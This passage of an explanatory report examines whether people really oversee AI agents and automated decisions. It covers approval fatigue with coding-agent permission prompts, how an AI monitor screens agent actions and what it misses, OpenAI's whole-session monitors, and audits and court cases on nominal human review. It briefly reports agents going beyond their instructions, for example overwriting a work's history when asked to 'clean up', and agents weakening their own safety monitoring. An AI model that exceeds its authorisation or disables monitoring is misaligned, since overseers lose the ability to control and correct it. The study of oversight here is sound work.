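The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. At one action every three seconds, a 45-minute turn would contain 900 actions without human involvement.

Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that users change how they supervise as they gain experience: new users approve each action and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it matters. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who works this way. He runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to reviewing the agent's work piece by piece when it affects other teams.

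The figures would also fit users who have largely stopped supervising and interrupt for other reasons. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically to stop a harmful action, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input, and people who reach 750 sessions may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

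*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers review an agent's approval requests less closely if they watch the agent and interrupt it. They may have moved their attention to where it is more useful, or they may read less because they assume they will notice a problem later.

#### Evidence from code review

The evidence on reviewing finished work is also uncertain. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall share of approvals rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient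 in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had only gained justified trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. Careful reviewers comment less on better code, and suppliers updated their agents during the seven-month study. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Without one, nobody can tell whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

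#### Data that would settle it

To tell whether users come to supervise less or just differently, researchers would need to know which actions were harmful and how many of the harmful ones users stopped. Suppose new users stop 30 of every 100 harmful actions, all by rejecting prompts. If the same users later stop 10 by rejecting prompts and 25 by interrupting, they are supervising differently and slightly better. If they later stop 10 by rejecting prompts and 5 by interrupting, they are supervising less.

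Researchers could get these figures by planting harmful actions in test sessions, or by having experts audit a random sample of real sessions. They would have to follow the same people over time and compare tasks of similar difficulty. For code review, they could count the defects that appear after approval. Few teams could supply such data now, since only 20 per cent of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited what their agents did.

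### Do people read what they approve?

Users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company reported 97 per cent in August 2026. A high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, although people often take both figures as signs of it. If 10 of every 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions, a perfectly attentive person who rejects only those accepts 99 per cent.

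An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. In the payslip task, an officer who had to approve each action would make 200 of her 250 decisions after the fiftieth prompt.

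The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so professionals protecting their own systems might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check works better than manual approval. Even so, the fall within sessions suggests that people pay less attention as prompts accumulate.

People in Yan's experiment who reviewed every action did much better, blocking about 60 per cent of the unrequested ones. They made only 18 decisions, more than a third of them about unrequested actions, and the prompts described each action in plain language. All three differences probably helped. Designers can reproduce only two of them, by asking for approval less often and by describing an action's effects instead of showing the command.

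Checking an agent's finished work is also difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

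Beginners fixed 17 per cent of these hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, while experience with agents had no detectable effect. A bank should therefore choose an overseer who knows lending over one who has used agents a lot. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they found the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that planted errors would have to be frequent to keep reviewers attentive.

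### Letting an AI monitor screen the actions

If people can't read every action, another AI system can screen the actions and pass only some to a person. Anthropic's version, called auto mode, has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans since August 2026. Anthropic describes the design as having four steps.

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo.
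2. A fast filter examines every other action and, when in doubt, flags it.
3. A slower check reconsiders the flagged actions and either allows or blocks them.
4. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

The monitor receives the user's requests and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence the result.

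In an early test, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions, equivalent to about one action in the payslip task. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" a piece of work doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history.

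In the experiment with paid testers, the monitor blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only 6 that it missed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943. A person who clicks through the same prompts adds almost nothing to such a monitor, so the bank should give its officers a different job, such as checking the plan or the letters. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

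#### Monitoring the whole sequence

Checking actions one at a time can miss a harmful sequence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after failures during internal use, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a limit its user has set, and it can pause the session and alert the user. At the bank, such a monitor could connect the customer files, the spreadsheet and the printing firm before the data left.

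This kind of monitoring leaves people very little to read. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reports that an earlier OpenAI system screened tens of millions of agent runs in five months and sent about 1,000 of them, at most one in 10,000, to people. People can examine 1,000 alerts carefully, but their control over all the other runs depends on the monitor.

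#### What remains of human control

When a monitor is used, people still choose the goal, set the limits, decide the cases the monitor refers to them and answer for the result. But no person is in the loop for most individual actions, and nobody is on the loop unless someone is watching. The monitor is the kind of non-human controller that TS 8200 allows, so the bank needs someone to oversee it.

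The person responsible for the monitor should regularly read a random sample of the actions it allowed, because its alerts can't reveal what it misses. No one else should be able to change its settings. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents powered by its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

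### Emerging rules for agents

Lawmakers have not settled which of these schemes an organisation should use. Anthropic argues that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says regulators should ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Other companies have given similar advice to the US standards institute NIST. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants people to review only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and that Perplexity and Anthropic both identify approval fatigue as a central weakness.

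These companies sell agents and gain from lighter requirements, but the experiments support their case against having users approve every action. Their advice is also compatible with Article 14 of the AI Act, which doesn't require a person to approve each step. The evidence for their alternative, having users monitor the agent and intervene, is weaker because nobody has yet shown that it stops more harm. A regulator who accepts the argument could still require organisations to measure how many harmful actions their overseers stop.

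#### China's planned mandatory standard

China is preparing a mandatory national standard specifically for AI agents, with the official English title "General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application". The Standardization Administration of China listed it in a notice of 27 June 2026 (国家标准委, 2026). The office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission is in charge of the standard, and the drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre. The project has 18 months, so it would finish around the end of 2027.

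The notice contains no requirements, so companies can't yet design agents to meet them. The voluntary ethics and safety guidelines of May 2026, which the China Electronics Standardization Institute also helped to draft, may indicate what the requirements will be. Jiang and Shi report that the institute's vice-president, Fan Kefeng, gave agents as an example of why AI applications are becoming more autonomous. The guidelines call for human intervention at "key stages", but that term would need a definition before anyone could enforce such a rule.

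#### Standards for connecting agents

China has already issued GB/Z 185-2026, a series on how agents from different suppliers connect to one another. "GB/Z" marks it as guidance. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), the seven parts cover the overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery of other agents, interaction between agents, and the use of external tools.

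Under the series, each agent has a unique identity code and must prove its identity before it works with another agent, so the bank could trace which agent asked the printing firm to send a letter. The registration service can also suspend or revoke an agent's account, which could give an overseer a means of control outside the agent itself.

None of the seven parts covers human approval. A record that the bank's agent sent 40 letters identifies the agent but does not show whether an officer authorised or read them. The mandatory standard could fill this gap by specifying which actions need a person's decision and what that person must see before deciding.

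## Auditing human control in operation

An auditor, a regulator or a court may have to find out whether people really make the decisions recorded under their names. An audit has to establish how officers handled last year's real applicants, because tests with inserted errors show only what officers can catch under test conditions.

### The evidence to collect

Every record that a bank can offer has more than one possible explanation, so an auditor needs several.

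| Evidence | What would suggest that people decide | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Officers take about as long as a proper check requires | A file left open over lunch counts as a long review |
| Overrides and their reasons | The reasons refer to facts in the particular file | Officers can choose "other" every time |
| Later reversals | The bank seldom has to correct a decision | It never learns about the good customers it refused |
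| Disagreement between overseers | Officers agree on the same file with the recommendation hidden | With the recommendation visible, they may agree because they all follow it |
| Appeals | Few appeals succeed | Most people never appeal |
| Logs of the screen | The officer opened the relevant documents before deciding | She may have opened them without reading them |

An average review time can hide very short reviews. An officer who spends 5 seconds on each of nine files and 9 minutes 15 seconds on the tenth averages a minute per file. The auditor should time a competent person doing the shortest proper check, then count the files that took less. The auditor can also check the logged average against staff rotas, because total working hours divided by total cases gives an upper limit on the true average.

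Reasons for overrides are most useful when someone else can verify them, as with "The payslip shows 2,900 euros, not 1,900" rather than "customer seems unreliable".

To measure how much the recommendation influences officers, the auditor can give similar files to different pairs of officers. If pairs agree on 97 of 100 files when they see the recommendation and on 80 when they don't, much of their agreement comes from the software.

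The log should let the auditor reconstruct what the officer saw and did: the software version, the recommendation, the documents available, which ones she opened and when, and whether she decided the case on its own or in a batch. A bank can't assume that its supplier's logs will include all this. The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, has clauses on events that help a deployer monitor the system and on events that may indicate a substantial modification. But the only clause title that mentions the people involved in a review concerns remote biometric identification. The bank should therefore specify in its contract with the supplier what the log must record.

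Without such records, the parties can dispute whether an algorithm was used at all. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that some US insurers facing lawsuits have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and that proving otherwise can be difficult.

### Why the override rate alone proves nothing

The override rate is simple to compute but easy to misread. Suppose two overseers each handle 10,000 cases with two possible outcomes, and the machine is wrong in 500 of each overseer's cases.

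| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden | 400 | 25 |
| Right outputs overridden | 100 | 475 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong outputs left in place | 100 | 475 |
| Errors after review | 200 | 950 |

Overseer A removes 300 errors and overseer B adds 450. B does no better than chance, since 500 cases picked at random would also include about 25 wrong outputs.

500 overrides could leave anywhere from 0 errors, if every override is justified, to 1,000, if none is. The override rate shows only that overseers can override the machine and sometimes do. A minimum quota would not help, because an officer could meet it by overriding at random.

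### Blind re-review

To tell A from B, the auditor needs a second judgement on a random sample of cases.

1. Draw 400 cases at random from each overseer's 10,000, including cases where she agreed with the machine.
2. Restore each file as it stood at the time, and hide the machine's recommendation, the overseer's decision and her name.
3. Have two experienced people decide each case independently, and a third settle any disagreement.
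4. Compare their verdict with both the machine's output and the final decision.

On average, A's sample would contain 8 wrong final decisions and B's would contain 38, while each sample would contain about 20 wrong machine outputs. With the usual 95 per cent margins, A's error rate is 2 per cent, plus or minus 1.4 points, and B's is 9.5 per cent, plus or minus 2.9, so the auditor could confidently tell them apart. At six minutes per file, reading each sample once takes 40 hours.

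A random sample of 400 contains only about 20 overrides. To find where the errors come from, the auditor can instead draw 100 overrides and 300 acceptances. About 20 of A's 100 overrides would be wrong, compared with 95 of B's. To estimate total errors, she then has to multiply each group's error rate by the group's full size, because this sample overrepresents overrides. For B, 95 per cent of 500 overrides and 5 per cent of 9,500 acceptances add up to the 950 errors.

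The re-review has to be blind because reviewers who saw the recommendation might follow it, and those who saw a colleague's decision might defend it. Blind reviewers will still make mistakes. If 3 per cent of their verdicts are wrong at random, A's error rate will appear to be 4.9 per cent, the machine's 7.7 and B's 11.9, which are all too high but still in the correct order. Mistakes that reviewers share with the original staff are more serious. If everyone at the bank ignores letters about hospital stays, reviewers from the bank will confirm the wrong refusals that result, so at least one reviewer should come from outside.

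Comparing overseers is fair only if they receive similar cases. If one overseer gets the routine files and another gets the difficult ones, the second will make more errors even if they are equally skilled.

Blind re-review measures whether decisions are right, but not who made them. An overseer who accepts everything leaves 500 errors, far fewer than B, even though B exercises judgement and that overseer does not. A regulator concerned with wrongful refusals should therefore worry more about B. The overseer who accepts everything should be the greater worry for a court deciding whether a person took part in the decision, and the court needs the logs and reasons as well as the re-review to decide that.

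### What courts and investigators have found

#### A score that decides the outcome

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered how much influence a credit score had, not how accurate it was. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her what her score was and broadly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It maintained that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

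The German court that referred the case had found that when a consumer's score is too low, banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases". On that basis, the CJEU held that the score plays a "determining role" and that producing it is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Otherwise, companies could avoid the article by treating the score as mere preparation. The applicant would also have nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender generally doesn't know how the agency computed the score.

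The ruling doesn't specify what percentage of decisions must follow the score. A high rate of agreement also doesn't by itself show that officers are deferring to the score, because officers who investigate every file will still usually agree with an accurate one. An auditor can learn more by comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 50, people who score 49 and 51 should be almost equally creditworthy. If officers refuse 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, the score is determining the outcome in these cases. If they refuse 55 and 45 per cent, they are relying largely on something else.

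#### A review without records

Uber's defence in Amsterdam failed mainly for lack of evidence. The company had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that software only flagged the suspected fraud and that two members of its risk team then made the decision. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's claim that a specialised team had investigated thoroughly, according to a summary by the law firm De Clercq.

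The appeal court disagreed in April 2023. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court held that Uber had dismissed three of the drivers by solely automated means. Uber had not explained how its staff influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had not shown the staff's work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases the team had decided after talking to the driver.

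The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made it plausible enough that a human had intervened. An interview is good evidence that someone looked at the case, but not that the driver could have changed the result. An auditor should ask how many interviews ended with the driver keeping the account. A company can also decide carefully from documents alone, but it would need records to prove that it did.

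The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers information about the automated decisions. In October 2023, Uber incurred a penalty of 584,000 euros for failing to comply, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2023).

The fourth driver could not obtain the same information, because the court applied the right to an explanation only to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this limit in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision. The limit also gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer in name only. The Austrian data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020.

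Uber had also argued that the information was a trade secret, but the appeal court did not accept this as a reason to withhold everything. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests involved.

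WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a 2026 collective claim in which a Dutch foundation alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. The district court had held in 2021 that the allocation of rides did not affect drivers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The foundation now cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48 per cent of drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour as a result of the automated decisions, losing 7,508 euros a year on average. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

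#### 1.2 seconds per claim

Using internal records, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022. The doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total.

Cigna's PxDx process compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which the company considers it acceptable. Former employees said doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One former Cigna doctor said signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

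The workload figures support this account independently of the recorded times. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent 40 eight-hour days on nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. Cigna also sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, which would have encouraged them to work quickly rather than review claims carefully.

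Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that doctors denied claims without examining them. It said the process speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm*, the company said that PxDx denials make up about 1 per cent of its claims and that the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. In court, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

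These replies don't explain the times or the workload, and ProPublica reports that Cigna did not respond to its detailed questions about the numbers. Whether PxDx counts as AI also matters little here, because a doctor who signs a denial without opening the file has the same influence on it whether it came from a simple list or a neural network.

A better defence would be that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they decided which diagnoses justify which tests. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, that could be a form of human control if the list reflects the relevant facts. In at least one case it didn't. Cigna refused to pay for a patient's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed the deficiency his doctor suspected. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer then found the test medically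 necessary, and Cigna paid. One case can't show how common such errors were.

This defence also fails if the insurer has promised that a doctor will assess each claim. In March 2025 Dale Drozd, a federal judge in California, allowed part of a lawsuit over PxDx to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), he did so because Cigna's own requirements call for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes a passage from the order about a medical director who merely "pushes the button".

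Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits and three plaintiffs' claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, but he let other claims go ahead. He did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the parties were still questioning witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

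#### What appeals leave out

A low appeal rate does not show that errors are rare. Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Across US health insurance, customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of more than 49 million denials in 2021, PBS News Hour reported from federal data. But in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, where patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, about 80 per cent of the appealed refusals were overturned, according to figures that a congressional committee chair cited and ProPublica reported.

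Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 5 per cent of them, and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed. That means at least 4,000 denials were wrong, but the error rate among the 95,000 that nobody appealed is unknown. The overall error rate would be 4 per cent if none of those were wrong, and 80 per cent if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The true rate is probably in between, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A blind re-review of 400 randomly chosen denials that nobody appealed would estimate the error rate for that group to within about 5 percentage points.

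### Who should answer for a failure

When an audit finds wrong decisions, the person whose name is on the file is the easiest to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in the paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over it, which protects the system and the organisations behind it.

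One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which operators received much of the blame. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Elish's evidence is case histories, so it shows how blame can shift to operators but not how often.

Official guidance can encourage the same shift. AESIA assigns final responsibility for a system's actions to people at the provider and the organisation using it, but in its passage on automation bias it assigns this responsibility to the people who interact with the system. An overseer could then be blamed for a bias that better design might have reduced.

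It is fairer to assign each duty to whoever has the power and knowledge to carry it out.

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Provider | Disclose known weaknesses; build a screen that shows the evidence, an override that works and a usable log |
| Deployer | Test the system before accepting it; give overseers enough time and authority; look for patterns across many cases; stop the system when necessary |
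| Overseer | Check the files she has time for; give honest reasons; report what she could not check |

Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 60 applicants because its software misreads handwritten payslips. The provider is mainly at fault if it knew about this weakness and didn't tell the bank. The bank's managers are mainly at fault if the provider warned the bank but they gave officers 1.2 minutes per file. An officer shares the blame if she had six minutes per file, the payslip beside the income figure and the freedom to override the software, but accepted the refusals without checking them. Several of these failures can occur together, and one party's fault doesn't excuse the others. In every case, the bank has to reopen the 60 applications.

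Elish's argument therefore doesn't excuse every overseer. If the reports about Cigna are accurate, the company created the batch process and the scorecards, but doctors who signed medical judgements they had not made also bear some responsibility.

An organisation can make it easier for overseers to be honest by adding a "not checked" button to their screen and not penalising anyone who uses it. If overseers mark 960 of 1,200 files a day as unchecked, the auditor learns that the software decides those 960 alone, and managers can't later claim they didn't know.
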